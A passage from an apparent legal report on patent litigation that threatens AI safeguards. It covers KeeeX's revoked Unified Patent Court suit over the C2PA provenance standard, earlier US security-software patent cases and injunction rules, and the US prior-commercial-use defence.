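| A mismatch reveals that the file has changed, or that a different function produced the stored fingerprint | Treats a mismatch as a sign of change; the record names the function used | Arguable: only the first explanation fits well |

A defendant has a good argument on the second row. If the "identification fingerprint" is only the hash, C2PA leaves too much out of the calculation, because the new hash doesn't depend on the rest of the record. If the fingerprint is the whole record, C2PA leaves out the right bits but then compares the new hash with only a small part of the fingerprint. KeeeX could reply that the signature protects the rest of the record, so the difference has no practical effect.

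Claim 1 is also limited to checking a file, so a company that only attaches records to AI-generated images doesn't carry out the claimed steps. But under the treaty that created the Unified Patent Court, where KeeeX sued, a company can also infringe by supplying others with the means to carry out an invention, if it knows or should know that they will use them to do so. Free checking software could fall under this rule.

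The owner of a patent still has to prove what the accused software does. In August 2026 the court's Paris division decided a case between the telecoms company Orange and the phone maker HMD. Orange had to show that products following an industry standard necessarily use every claimed feature, according to Mondaq's *LD Paris, August 19, 2026, Infringement Action With Conditional Counterclaim For Revocation*. That could be difficult with C2PA, which lets developers choose, for instance, to keep the record in a separate file. Software that handled only separate records would probably fall outside claim 1, which requires a fingerprint inside the file. It would also be a worse safeguard, because the record is lost when somebody forwards the picture without it.

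### The fight before the trial

KeeeX filed its suit in Paris on 17 June 2025. According to ip fray, it was one of a record 31 infringement suits filed with the court that month. The patent came out of research at Aix-Marseille University and the CNRS, France's national research organisation.

KeeeX sells its own software for certifying files, so it isn't a firm that only sues. KeeeX (2025) says the software is used in 62 countries and has authenticated more than 65 million files. A free standard backed by Adobe and OpenAI threatens that business, and the company complained in particular that the defendants were "making the protected process open source worldwide". It therefore sued the C2PA organisation too, along with Joint Development Foundation Projects, the non-profit that runs it.

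The first big dispute was over which countries the Unified Patent Court's ruling could cover. The court decides patent cases for a group of EU countries, and KeeeX's patent was in force in eight of them: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. KeeeX also wanted the ruling to cover Britain, Ireland, Norway, Poland, Spain and Switzerland, and the court's Paris division agreed.

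The court's appeal judges reversed that on 13 March 2026. As the Unified Patent Court's *Order* (2026) explains, every defendant had its registered office outside the court's territory. KeeeX could sue them there only because it alleged that they had caused harm there, so the court could rule only on that harm. European rules can sometimes extend a case further if a defendant has substantial assets in the territory, but KeeeX did not mention such assets when it filed.

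The appeal judges ruled less favourably for people who publish free software. They held that the Paris division could hear the case because people in France could reach the defendants' checking software on the internet, whether or not anyone had aimed it at France. A volunteer in Canada who puts a free safeguard online could therefore be sued in the same court, although the patent owner would still have to prove infringement.

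KeeeX originally claimed more than 7 billion euros, according to the Unified Patent Court's *Procedural Order* (2026) of 1 June. The law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Adobe & Ors v KEEEX (UPC-CoA-95/2026)*, gives about 5.6 billion for financial harm and 1 billion for other harm. In September 2025 the parties agreed to postpone the full calculation until after a ruling on infringement. In March 2026 KeeeX asked for an interim payment of 120 million euros.

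Adobe objected that the sum was too large to be provisional, and that KeeeX had given up its money claims for this stage of the case. The Paris judges rejected both objections because their September order had expressly left room for an interim claim, and 120 million was a small percentage of the original demand. In July, the appeal judges declined to intervene. These rulings did not mean that the defendants owed KeeeX anything, because KeeeX still had to win on infringement.

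The defendants also worried about recovering their legal costs if KeeeX lost. Adobe asked the court to order KeeeX to provide 5 million euros as security for those costs. The Paris division ordered 50,000 euros, according to EPLAW's *Adobe Inc., Adobe Systems Software Ireland Limited v. KEEEX SAS*. Osborne Clarke's *Keeex v Adobe (UPC_CFI_530/2025)* reports a total of 200,000 euros, which would fit if each of the four groups of defendants got 50,000.

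In July 2026 the court accepted the 120 million euro claim as a reason to increase the security, because the defendants had to prepare extra arguments against it. Adobe had devoted 18 pages of one filing to that claim. But the judges also had to take KeeeX's small size into account, as Bek explains in *LD Paris, July 20, 2026, Order*. This keeps the courts open to small inventors, but it also means that a defendant who wins may struggle to recover its legal costs.

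The defendants asked the court to revoke the patent, and KeeeX tried to save it by proposing new wording in March 2026. The defendants responded in May with ten more pieces of prior art. In June KeeeX proposed another version, meant to clarify the difference between a "fingerprint" and a "signature".

That difference mattered because signed files already existed by 2013. When software signs a PDF, for example, it hashes the whole file except the place where the signature will go. Claim 1 looks a lot like that older method if KeeeX's "fingerprint" can be a signature, and has a better chance of being new if it can't.

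The judges refused to let KeeeX amend its patent a second time. According to the Unified Patent Court's *Procedural Order* (2026) of 29 July, an owner can amend a patent again only if it could not have done so earlier with due diligence and the change doesn't unreasonably hamper the other side. Wanting to answer the defendants' criticisms wasn't enough. The court also stopped KeeeX from adding two more Truepic products to the case, because KeeeX had known enough about them when it first sued.

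### The decision of 17 November 2026

KeeeX lost. The Paris division held claim 1 invalid because it contained something that was not in the original application, according to the law firm Bardehle Pagenberg's account of the decision, *LD Paris, November 17, 2026, UPC_CFI_530 2025, Decision On Data Block Integrity* (2026).

The problem was the last element in the table, the idea that a mismatch can reveal the use of a different calculation function. The applicants had added it while the European Patent Office was examining the application. European law allows an applicant to add only what a skilled reader could derive "directly and unambiguously" from the application as filed. The original application didn't say that a mismatch by itself reveals a different function, and the court would not infer this.

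This strict rule is justified because without it an applicant could file a vague description, wait to see what others build, and then add that to the claims while keeping the early filing date.

The court also held the dependent claims that KeeeX had asserted invalid. A dependent claim adds conditions to the main claim, and these can keep it valid even if the main claim is not, but the patent owner has to explain why they do. The court required that explanation in writing, and KeeeX had made the argument only at the hearing.

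KeeeX's attempts to amend the patent also failed. It tried to delete every mention of digital signatures from the patent's description to avoid the prior art. The court held that an owner may adapt the description to match an amended claim but may not give the patent a fundamentally new meaning, because other companies rely on its wording. The court also rejected versions that deleted a dependent claim the defendants had never challenged.

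*CD Paris, March 30, 2026, Decision, UPC_CFI_258/2025* (Fischer, 2026) reports that, in another case at the same court, a claim that nobody had challenged could survive the loss of the main claim. Some narrow part of KeeeX's patent may therefore still be in force even in the eight countries. A developer who reads that the court "revoked the patent" should check which claims are left.

Bardehle Pagenberg report no finding on whether C2PA infringes, and the court did not need to make one after revoking the claims that KeeeX relied on. They list the novelty rule among the provisions involved, so prior art may have played some part, but the reason they give for revoking claim 1 is the added feature. The result is less reassuring for other safeguards because it depended on a drafting mistake made years before C2PA existed. If the applicants had left that feature out, the court would have had to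 decide whether the method was new and whether C2PA used it.

KeeeX can appeal within two months of receiving the decision, which gives it until January 2027. No appeal was publicly known by early December 2026. If KeeeX appeals, the revocation is automatically suspended until the appeal ends. The court's appeal judges confirmed this in September 2026 in a case involving the drug company Gilead, according to *Unified Patent Court* (2026), legaland.tech's digest of the court's decisions.

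The ruling also applies only within the court's territory. In July 2025 the patent was also in force in eight other countries, including Britain, Spain and Switzerland, and KeeeX could sue in their national courts. Defendants there could raise the same objection, because the rule about added material comes from a convention that all these countries have signed. KeeeX says it has also applied for patents in the United States, where courts are generally less strict about new wording in claims.

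### Why neither free licences nor prior use helped

C2PA was under threat for exactly 17 months, from the filing of the lawsuit to the decision. KeeeX said publicly that it might sue others besides the companies it had named, and ip fray pointed out that there would be many potential defendants if claim 1 covered the standard.

Under C2PA's patent policy, participants commit to license, free of charge, the patents that the standard needs. KeeeX had never joined, so it had made no such commitment. The policy usefully removes the risk that one member will sue another over those patents, but it doesn't protect members from patent holders outside the group.

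A prior-use defence could not have helped. The defence depends on the patent's dates, which published accounts report differently. Wolters Kluwer gives a first application on 22 January 2013 and a second on 15 January 2014, while ip fray gives a "2014 priority date". Wolters Kluwer's account is more plausible, because an applicant has twelve months to file a later application that keeps the date of the first, and 15 January 2014 is a week inside that limit. The patent's twenty-year term runs from the later application, which explains why ip fray expects it to expire in 2034.

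The date for judging novelty is therefore probably January 2013. C2PA began in 2021, about seven years after even the later date, so nobody could claim prior use based on the standard itself. A member that had used a similar check before 2013 might have had its own defence, but that defence would not have covered everyone else who adopted the standard.

A patent search might have helped C2PA's founders. Patent applications are usually published after 18 months, so this one would have become public around the middle of 2014. They could have found it when they started work if they had searched for file verification rather than for fake images or AI. They could then have looked for prior art, asked for a licence or changed the design before thousands of products depended on it.

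Changing a standard after that is much harder, because cameras, editing programs and websites have to read the same records, and old files have to stay readable. Some laws now also require companies to mark AI-generated content, so switching the feature off may not be an option. The defendants could have argued that an injunction would harm the public by making fakes harder to detect. ip fray expected this argument, but noted that the court had so far given such arguments little weight.

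We can't tell from one lawsuit how often this will happen. Other recent patent suits against AI companies have had different targets. Before KeeeX, the only known patent suit against OpenAI was an American case over its video generator, and it failed because the plaintiff couldn't find a lawyer. In 2026 the University of Tennessee Research Foundation sued Anthropic over its AI products. Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five patents (Quinn, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*).

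Those products earn money, so they are the more obvious target for anyone seeking damages, and a company that loses can redesign its own product without asking its competitors. KeeeX sued over something its defendants gave away, but still asked for billions.

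## Lawsuits over earlier security software

Spam filters, virus scanners and network monitors do for ordinary computers much of what safeguards do for AI models. Companies have been suing each other over such software since the 1990s, and those lawsuits provide a much longer record than the KeeeX case. In the biggest of them, a judge ordered Cisco to pay about $1.9 billion, but later rulings cancelled the whole award.

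### Spam filters

Intellectual Ventures, a firm that buys patents and licenses them, sued Symantec and Trend Micro, which make anti-virus and anti-spam software. One of its patents covered a way to recognise unwanted email. Under claim 9, many computers each calculate an identifier from the contents of a file and send it to a central system. The central system compares the identifier with others and, on request, reports to a computer what kind of file it has. For example, if ten thousand people receive emails with the same identifier within an hour, the emails are probably spam.

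A jury found that Symantec did not infringe that patent but did infringe two others. It awarded $9 million for a patent on routing email according to rules and $8 million for one on screening for viruses inside the telephone network. The trial judge then held the email patents ineligible, and the Federal Circuit agreed in *Intellectual Ventures I LLC v. Symantec Corp* (Dyk, Mayer and Stoll, 2016). The majority also struck down the virus-screening claim, as RPX's *Federal Circuit Expands Alice Ruling After IV Appeals Invalidation of Two Patents* (2016) reports, so Intellectual Ventures got nothing.

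Dyk compared filtering email to looking at an envelope and throwing the letter away unopened. Intellectual Ventures pointed out that the jury had not found the claims old or obvious, but Dyk answered that an idea can be new and still be abstract. The company also argued that its method protected users sooner after somebody discovered a virus. This argument failed because the claims didn't require automatic updates or any other way of providing that faster protection.

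Even without *Recentive*, a patent on a prompt filter could fail for the same reason if its description explains a clever mechanism but its claims cover only receiving text, classifying it and reporting the result.

### Malware scanners

Finjan, a security company, had more success with its patents on protecting computers from malware. In *Finjan v. Secure Computing* (2010), one claim, from a patent that has since expired, covered a server that receives a program on its way to a user's computer. The server compares a list of suspicious operations the program might attempt with a security policy, and stops the program from running if it would break the policy. A monitor that checks an AI agent's commands before they run works in much the same way.

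The jury awarded Finjan $9.18 million against Secure Computing. The judge increased the sum because the infringement was wilful, and also issued an injunction. The Federal Circuit upheld most of this. Secure Computing had shipped products with the scanning modules locked, and customers had to buy a key to use them. The court agreed that these products infringed Finjan's system claims, because the code was already in them. A developer who ships a safeguard switched off could therefore infringe some claims before any customer switches it on.

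Infringing Finjan's method claims required carrying out the steps in the United States. Finjan had proved only that Secure Computing ran a test in Germany, so the court overturned the verdict on those claims.

Finjan had sold its main product business and relied on licensing by the time it sued Blue Coat. The most valuable patent in that case covered scanning a program and attaching the results to it as a security profile before a web server makes the program available for download. The Federal Circuit held that the claim to this method was eligible for a patent, according to the law firm Harness IP. Older scanners looked for previously identified viruses, while Finjan's profile recorded potentially dangerous behaviour, so it could also help against new ones. The court saw this as an improvement in how computers work, which it had not found in the email patents.

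In *Finjan, Inc. v. Blue Coat Systems, Inc.* (Dyk, 2018), a jury awarded Finjan about $39.5 million for four patents. The appeal court upheld $6 million for one patent and about $1.6 million for another. According to IPWatchdog, it reversed $7.8 million for a third because Finjan hadn't proved infringement. It sent the remaining $24 million back to the trial court.

Finjan arrived at the $24 million by multiplying the number of people who used a component of Blue Coat's software by a royalty of $8 each. That count was too broad because the component also did things the patent did not cover, and NDTexBlog's *Finjan v. Blue Coat Systems* notes that the court found no support for the $8 figure. An AI company could likewise object if a patent owner demanded a share of all its chatbot revenue for one filter.

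### Network monitors

SRI International, a Californian research institute, sued Cisco over a patented way to detect intruders. The main patent claim in *SRI v. Cisco* covers several monitors placed around a company's network. Each monitor looks for suspicious activity in particular kinds of traffic data, and a higher-level monitor combines their reports. In 2016 a jury awarded SRI $23.66 million, which the judge doubled.

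The Federal Circuit upheld the eligibility of SRI's patents in 2019, over a dissent by Judge Lourie, because the claims described a specific technique for solving a problem in computer networks. It also set aside the finding that Cisco had infringed wilfully, which covered a period before Cisco knew about the patents. The trial judge had criticised Cisco because its engineers did not read the patents until SRI's lawyers questioned them, but the appeal court considered this unremarkable for a large company. In 2021, after further proceedings, the appeal court restored the finding of wilful infringement for the later period and the doubled damages.

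Centripetal, a Virginia security company, won a far larger award against Cisco but later lost it. In October 2020 Judge Henry Morgan set damages at $756 million, multiplied them by 2.5 for wilful infringement, and added interest. With future royalties, the total would have exceeded $2.66 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cisco Knocks Out Trio of Centripetal Patents With Appellate Win* (2026). Morgan believed that Cisco had learned about Centripetal's technology in confidential meetings and copied it, so the award was not simply a penalty for independent invention.

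Morgan had discovered before the judgment that his wife owned less than $5,000 of Cisco stock, so the Federal Circuit set the judgment aside in 2022. A new judge considered the same evidence and found that Cisco infringed none of the three patents before her. The Federal Circuit affirmed her decision in April 2026.

One of the three patents concerned stopping thieves from sending data out of a network. Its claim 18 requires a system to discard packets (the small units in which networks carry data) that belong to a "particular type of data transfer". Cisco's equipment checked only where packets came from and where they were going, and discarded those sent from a quarantined device to a restricted destination. *Centripetal Networks, LLC v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (Dyk, 2026) explained that the patent required a second check, on the method of communication, such as whether somebody was reading or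 writing a file. Centripetal had stressed both checks to the patent office when it defended the patent against earlier work.

Centripetal has asked the Supreme Court to revive the case, arguing that the judge adopted a new reading of the claim too late for the company to respond (Davis, 2026, *Centripetal Asks Justices To Revive $2.6B Cisco Patent Case*). Cisco urged the court to refuse in November 2026 (Lidgett, 2026, *Cisco Urges Justices To Reject $2.6B Centripetal Patent Case*). In June, the patent office's trial board held for a second time that another patent from the original judgment was obvious, and Centripetal asked the office's director to reverse that decision (Davis, 2026, *Centripetal Seeks Squires Reversal Of Cisco Patent Win*).

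Centripetal's American case against Palo Alto Networks, another large security company, has gone better so far. It began in 2021 and at one stage involved 13 patents, but patent-office reviews helped to cut that to four by the trial, according to RPX (2024). In January 2024 a jury awarded Centripetal $151.5 million and found that the infringement wasn't wilful. The judge later found no infringement of one of the four patents and reduced the sum to $113.6 million. Palo Alto Networks had posted a bond, so it did not have to pay while the appeals continued, according to its 2025 annual report, under *Commitments and Contingencies*.

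The patent office has twice upheld one of the patents behind that award, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palo Alto Loses Renewed Bid to Void Patent in $114 Million Loss* (2025). Other Centripetal patents have been ruled invalid. Kass's *Fed. Circ. Upholds Another Centripetal Loss Over Firewall IP* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the Federal Circuit agreed that a firewall patent was invalid, in a case brought by the equipment maker Keysight.

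### When American courts order a company to stop

Damages can ruin a small company, but a firm that can afford them may be able to keep its safeguard running unless the court also issues an injunction. Until 2006, American courts issued injunctions almost automatically once an owner had won. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *eBay v. MercExchange*. A patent owner must now show that:

- it has suffered an injury that cannot be undone;
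- money would not be adequate compensation;
- an injunction is fair, given the hardship to each side;
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Patent owners that sell competing products usually find the first two points easier to prove, because they can lose customers for good. Law professor Christopher Seaman studied rulings from 2006 to 2013 in *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (2016). Courts granted almost three quarters of the injunction requests, but only 16 percent of those from firms that mainly license and enforce patents.

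The security cases roughly fit this pattern. Finjan still sold products that competed with Secure Computing's when it won an injunction against that company. SRI, a research organization, got a 3.5 percent royalty on Cisco's later sales.

Centripetal competed with Cisco, but Judge Morgan still refused an injunction in 2020 because he thought it would seriously disrupt Cisco's customers and harm the public. He instead ordered Cisco to pay a royalty of 10 percent on the relevant revenue for three years and 5 percent for another three. The Federal Circuit later set aside the whole judgment, so the refusal isn't a precedent, but a developer could still use the reasoning. If thousands of companies rely on a filter to block attacks, an order to switch it off would also hurt people outside the dispute.

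The patent owner could reply that those companies can buy its filter instead. The public-interest argument is therefore weaker if customers can quickly switch to an equally good alternative, and stronger if the safeguard is built deep into a product or a shared standard.

A judge can also limit an injunction. In *i4i v. Microsoft* (2010), a dispute over a feature of Microsoft Word, the Federal Circuit upheld an order that stopped new sales but let existing customers keep using their copies. The court also gave Microsoft five months to comply. An exception for existing copies would work well for a filter that customers run themselves. If the developer runs the filter on its own servers, every new prompt is another use, so the judge would have to allow time for a replacement.

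The International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports of infringing goods, doesn't apply the *eBay* test. It must consider public health and welfare before blocking imports, but it doesn't consider whether money would be enough to compensate the patent owner. In 2005 it barred imports of Fortinet firewalls that infringed a Trend Micro patent on virus scanning. Centripetal sought an import ban against Keysight and failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Keysight Survives Appellate Bid Over Trade Agency Patent Ruling* (2026). The Federal Circuit has held that the agency's power covers physical goods and not files sent over the internet, so the agency can block imports of a physical firewall but not a downloaded prompt filter.

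Patent injunctions may become more common in the United States. In June 2025 the patent office and the Justice Department told a Texas court, in *Radian Memory Systems v. Samsung*, that a patent owner can suffer irreparable harm even if it has no products of its own.

### Injunctions at the Unified Patent Court

The Unified Patent Court normally orders an infringer to stop. Under its founding treaty, the court "may" grant an injunction, but the judges treat refusal as the exception, and the patent owner doesn't have to pass a test like the one in *eBay*.

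In its case against Palo Alto Networks, Centripetal asked the court to ban sales in Germany and France, order the company to recall products from customers and destroy the remaining stock, and set penalties of up to 100,000 euros for each day it disobeyed. Centripetal asked for only 100,000 euros in interim damages.

Centripetal's patent claim covered a monitor that estimates how likely each recorded event is to need reporting. The monitor makes one estimate with a fixed algorithm and another with machine learning, combines them, and ranks the events for analysts. Many systems that watch AI agents could use similar scoring to decide which alerts a person should see first, though the claim was limited to network traffic.

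The Unified Patent Court (2025) revoked the patent for both countries on 19 December and rejected all of Centripetal's proposed amendments. The judges relied heavily on an earlier American patent application that described a learning algorithm trained on past events. Centripetal appealed in February 2026, and the case was still in its written phase that April, according to GreyB's *Centripetal vs. Palo Alto Networks* (2026).

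Proportionality can still limit what the court orders. EU law requires remedies for infringement to be proportionate, and the treaty requires judges to consider other people's interests before they order a recall or destruction. Keysight tried to use these rules against Centripetal in a case decided on 5 December (Unified Patent Court, 2025). It asked the judges to refuse an injunction if they found infringement or, failing that, to let it pay compensation instead or have at least six months before an injunction took effect. The judges didn't need to rule on these requests, because Centripetal hadn't shown that Keysight's products chose between analysis systems in the way the patent required.

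A dispute over artificial heart valves gives a better idea of what the court might accept. In November 2024 its Munich division ordered the Indian company Meril to stop selling valves that infringed an Edwards Lifesciences patent. The order exempted the largest sizes, which some patients could not get elsewhere. By analogy, a developer would do better to identify particular users who have no other protection than to argue that its safeguard benefits everyone. It could also ask for time to install a replacement.

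Since 2021, German law has given national courts a similar power. They can restrict an injunction that would cause disproportionate hardship to the infringer or third parties, and the patent owner then receives appropriate compensation. German courts have rarely used this power.

### Use for the US government

Another US rule can prevent an injunction. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, a patent owner can't stop the federal government from using an invention. The owner can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation". The rule also protects contractors who use the invention for the government with its authorisation or consent.

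If a federal agency hires a company to screen prompts for its chatbot, the company can usually keep running its filter even if it infringes a patent. The company may still have to pay, because many government contracts require the supplier to reimburse the government for what it pays the patent owner. This protection doesn't apply when the company sells the same filter to a bank.

In *Advanced Software v. Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis* (2009), the Federal Circuit applied Section 1498 to a security tool. Several Federal Reserve banks had used a system to detect forged Treasury cheques. The court held that they did so for the government, so the patent owner couldn't sue them.

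A company may be able to rely on section 1498 without a government contract. In *IRIS v. Japan Airlines* (2014), a patent owner sued an airline over how it checked electronic passports. The court threw out the suit because federal law required the airline to examine passports, and doing so helped the government control the border. A company could try this argument if federal law made it use a particular safeguard. The argument would be harder to win if the law mainly protected the company's own customers, or if the company could have chosen a method that didn't infringe. A state law requiring labels on AI-generated images would not be enough, because section 1498 covers only use for the federal government.

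### What court records leave out

Court records show little about settlements, because the parties usually keep the terms secret. Palo Alto Networks' *Commitments and Contingencies* is a rare public disclosure. It reports that in January 2020 the company paid $50 million to extend for seven years an agreement that it and another party would not sue each other. It doesn't name the other party or the patents. The payment was more than twice what the jury awarded SRI, but a search of court judgments would not find it.

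The sums that courts approve can also be a poor guide to what companies pay. Symantec, which had bought Blue Coat, agreed in 2018 to pay Finjan $65 million to settle their disputes. That was far more than the roughly $7.6 million the Federal Circuit had just upheld, though the settlement covered other lawsuits too. The figure is public because Finjan was a listed company and announced it.

Patent claims can also harm customers and people who never receive a product. Palo Alto Networks promises to defend its customers against patent claims, but generally limits what it will pay to the amount the customer spent in the previous twelve months. Developers may also abandon a feature after a warning letter, or decide not to build it after a patent search. Nobody has to report such decisions, and users may never know that they lost a safeguard.

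It is hard to say which lawsuits belong in the record, because a lawsuit against a security product may involve a patent that doesn't cover a security method. In March 2026 the Swedish company Sectra sued Cisco and Fortinet over network security products, but Law360's *No AI Review Of Code In Cisco, Fortinet IP Case, Judge Says* (2026) describes a patent on switching mobile devices between Wi-Fi and cellular connections.

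The cases in this section are not a random sample either. They involve large companies that could afford years of litigation, and most reached an appeal court because a great deal of money was at stake. A small developer can't use them to estimate how likely it is to receive a warning letter, or how much the sender would accept to settle.

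## The American defence of prior commercial use

The American prior-use defence is in section 273 of the patent statute. It ought to suit firms that have used an invention privately and have no publication or sale to cite.

Very few defendants have benefited from the prior commercial use defence. Klarquist's *Sec. 273*, part of a law firm's guide for litigators, advises readers to "Read it, and then forget it", and says that reportedly nobody had used the defence successfully by September 2015. It has since succeeded once, in an early ruling about a system that inspects railway tracks.

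### From business methods to all commercial processes

Congress created the defence in November 1999. The year before, the Federal Circuit had held that inventors could patent methods of doing business. Banks and insurers had been using such methods in secret for years, and they worried that outsiders would now patent them. The first version of section 273 therefore covered only business methods. Hartmann (2013) writes in *The New Prior User Rights Defense* that defendants rarely relied on it.

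The old version was more generous in one respect. The defendant had to have the method working at least a year before the patent's filing date, but commercial use could start at any time before that date. Now commercial use must have started at least a year before the filing date.

In 2011 Congress extended the defence to all kinds of processes. The new version applies to patents granted on or after 16 September 2011, including all the patents on language-model safeguards discussed so far. Some patent lawyers objected that one company's trade secret could now trump another company's federal patent (Neu 2013). That somewhat overstates the effect, because the patent remains valid even when the defence succeeds.

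### What a defendant has to prove

The U.S. Code limits the defence to a process, or to a machine, product or material used in a commercial process. A filter that checks a company's incoming prompts fits easily. Patents often claim the same method again as a computer system, as HiddenLayer's does, and the defence also covers the system if the company uses it in its business. A phone maker that sells handsets with a built-in filter would have more trouble, because most of its customers don't use their phones in a commercial process. It would do better to argue that its earlier sales are prior art.

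The use must be commercial, but it can be internal or lead to an arm's-length sale (one between independent parties) of a "useful end result". The 1999 text, reproduced in OpenJurist's *35 USC 273*, expressly included uses that the public knew nothing about. Congress dropped those words in 2011, but internal uses are usually secret, and Lemley reads the present text as covering secret use too.

Use abroad doesn't count towards the defence, so a firm that ran its filter only on German servers in 2023 and moved it to California in 2025 could not rely on its use in Germany. This rule is harder to apply to cloud services. In a 2005 case about the BlackBerry email service, the Federal Circuit held that a company uses a patented method in the United States only if every step takes place there. If courts read section 273 the same way, a filter whose classifier ran in Dublin would not qualify, even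 if all its users were in Chicago.

The use must also have taken place at least one year before the patent's filing date or the date the inventor made the invention public, whichever came first. The firm with the chatbot switched its filter on in February 2023, and its rival applied for a patent in June 2024. The cut-off is June 2023, so the firm meets it by about four months.

Suppose, though, that the rival had described its method in a blog post in January 2024. The post doesn't harm the rival's own patent, but it moves the cut-off for prior use to January 2023, and the firm misses it by a month. A disclosure by someone who got the invention from the inventor, directly or indirectly, can have the same effect (National Law Review, 2014). To work out the cut-off, a developer therefore has to check the inventor's blog posts, talks and code as well as the patent.

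The defendant must have acted in good faith, which the statute doesn't define. The statute denies the defence to anyone who derived the invention from the patent owner or from someone in a close legal relationship with the owner. If a start-up demonstrates its filter to a bank and the bank's engineers build a copy, the bank has no defence, however early it started using the copy.

A company can also lose the defence by abandoning the use. If the firm with the chatbot replaced its filter with a supplier's product in 2024 and went back to its own in 2026, it could not rely on its 2023 use to defend the new use. A short outage or a weekend of maintenance should not amount to abandonment, but the firm may need records to prove that the interruption was temporary.

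The defendant has to prove the defence by clear and convincing evidence, the same high standard that applies to proving a patent invalid. Each side in an American patent case normally pays its own lawyers, but in an exceptional case the court may order the loser to pay the winner's fees as well as its own. If a defendant infringes and had no reasonable basis for pleading prior use, the court must treat the case as exceptional, though it may still decline to award fees.

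Waiting for better evidence before pleading the defence is also risky. Akin Gump's *Noninfringement Defense Based on Prior Commercial Use Under 35 U.S.C. § 273* (2024) describes a defendant that first raised prior use just before the final pretrial conference. The judge struck out the defence as too late. A defendant normally has 21 days to answer a complaint, although courts often allow more time or later amendments. A company that has to reconstruct a five-year-old filter could easily spend those 21 days just finding the code.

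### What the winner can keep doing

A successful defendant can continue the specific use it has proved, and can increase the volume of that use, but it doesn't get a licence to the whole patent. For example, a filter that checked a thousand prompts a day before the cut-off can now check ten million.

The defendant can also improve what it was doing, as long as the improvement does not infringe "additional specifically claimed subject matter". A faster version of the old filter should be protected, but the defence may not cover a version that adds a feature from one of the patent's other claims.

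The defence also gives some protection to the earlier user's customers. When the earlier user sells a useful end result, the patent owner's rights in it run out, just as they would if the patent owner had sold it. Without that rule, a patent owner who lost to the earlier user could sue that user's customers.

### Four rulings in thirteen years

Lemley and a research assistant searched the legal database Westlaw for opinions that cited section 273, up to 3 October 2024, and found 46. Most cited the old version or mentioned the section without applying it. Only four, all from trial courts, decided anything of substance about the present defence. Lemley did not count two other cases in which the defendants had failed to plead the defence properly.

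Defendants raised the old first-to-invent defence, which Congress abolished, much more often than prior commercial use. Lemley counts 30 Federal Circuit decisions on it since 1999, nearly all of them before the law changed.

The only success came in a dispute between two companies that make systems for inspecting railway tracks. Pavemetrics sells one that uses lasers, computer vision and deep learning. Its competitor Tetra Tech threatened to sue, so in February 2021 Pavemetrics asked a court in Los Angeles to declare that it didn't infringe. Tetra Tech countered by asking for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped sales before any trial.

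The judge refused in April 2021. According to Lemley, there was evidence that Pavemetrics had sold materially the same product for at least two years before the patent's effective filing date. If the product infringed now, it would have infringed then, and section 273 would protect Pavemetrics. The parties disagreed about whether one early use had a particular feature of the claim, but the judge could point to other early uses that had it.

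That is useful for a company with a safeguard, because an injunction granted at the start of a case could force the company to switch the safeguard off for years. But Pavemetrics only had to raise a substantial question to avoid the injunction, not prove prior use by clear and convincing evidence. The ruling also had other grounds. Knobbe Martens, the law firm that represented Pavemetrics, attributes the win to non-infringement and invalidity and doesn't mention prior use.

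In August 2022 a jury found that Pavemetrics did not infringe and that the patents were invalid for obviousness (Bloomberg Law, *Pavemetrics Wins Jury Trial in Tetra Tech 3D Rail Patent Dispute*, 2022). The following January the judge ordered a new trial because Pavemetrics' lawyers had suggested to the jury that the trial was about corporate greed (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Pavemetrics Systems, Inc. v. Tetra Tech, Inc*, 2023). The companies settled in April 2023, a few weeks before the retrial, so the case never produced a final decision (Atkins, *Patent Fight Sent To Retrial Over 'Greed' Comments Settles*, 2023).

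Pelican sued Hobie Cat in 2020 in a case about kayaks, and the defence failed. Hobie Cat relied on two prototypes that lacked some features of Pelican's claims. It argued that the prototypes only had to share the patent's general subject matter, but in February 2023 the court held that an earlier use must have every feature of the claim. Patsnap's *Pelican International, Inc. v. Hobie Cat, Co* records that the suit was dismissed that July and that Pelican cannot bring it again. Such dismissals often follow a settlement, so this one doesn't show that Hobie Cat would have won.

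The kayak ruling is important for software because early versions are usually simpler than later ones. If a filter gained a claimed feature only after the cut-off, its earlier versions would not support the defence, just as the prototypes did not.

The third case was about a project to mix waste at a treatment plant in Rensselaer County, New York. Vaughan, which makes pumps that chop up solids in wastewater, sued Global Bio-Fuels Technology for offering to supply a system that allegedly used Vaughan's patented parts. Global Bio-Fuels replied that its offer was based on an existing pump, the Chop-X.

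Lemley describes the court as striking out the defence because the pump was only one component of the invention, but a later order by Magistrate Judge Treece (2014), in *Vaughan Company v. Global Bio-Fuels Technology, LLC et al*, describes a less definite ruling. Global Bio-Fuels had asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the ground of prior rights. Judge Hurd refused in October 2013 because Vaughan was accusing whatever Global Bio-Fuels intended to install, not the Chop-X by itself, and nobody yet knew what would be installed. The ruling shows that using one part early doesn't dispose of a claim to the whole system, but it shows little about how a court would judge prior use after hearing the evidence.

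The last case concerned who may use the defence. Dunnhumby and Emnos analyse shopping data for retailers. Dunnhumby sued Emnos, which pleaded that its parent company had used the invention early enough. But the parent hadn't controlled Emnos at the time.

Emnos had a reasonable argument from the statute's text, which lets a company rely on an earlier use by an entity that "controls" it. The verb is in the present tense, and the parent controlled Emnos by the time of the lawsuit. Judge St. Eve rejected this argument in June 2014, writing that Emnos's reading would give "an unintended windfall for after-acquired entities" (quoted in Docket Report, *Prior Commercial Use Defense Does Not Apply to Later-Acquired Entities*, 2014). Other judges don't have to follow her order, but a company planning an acquisition should assume that they might.

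### Why so few defendants use it

Lemley considers several possible reasons why there have been only four rulings. One is that patent owners often sue late, so for years most of the patents in court predated the 2011 law. But more than two thirds of the patents now in force come under that law, and the expected cases still haven't appeared.

Perhaps secret users rarely get sued because patent owners can't see what they are doing. This seems likely to matter for safeguards, which mostly run on private servers. Lemley accepts this as part of the explanation but notes that the old law produced plenty of suits involving non-public uses. Another possible explanation is that early users now file their own patent applications, but the number of patents did not jump around March 2013, when the first-to-file rule took effect, as it should have if this were true.

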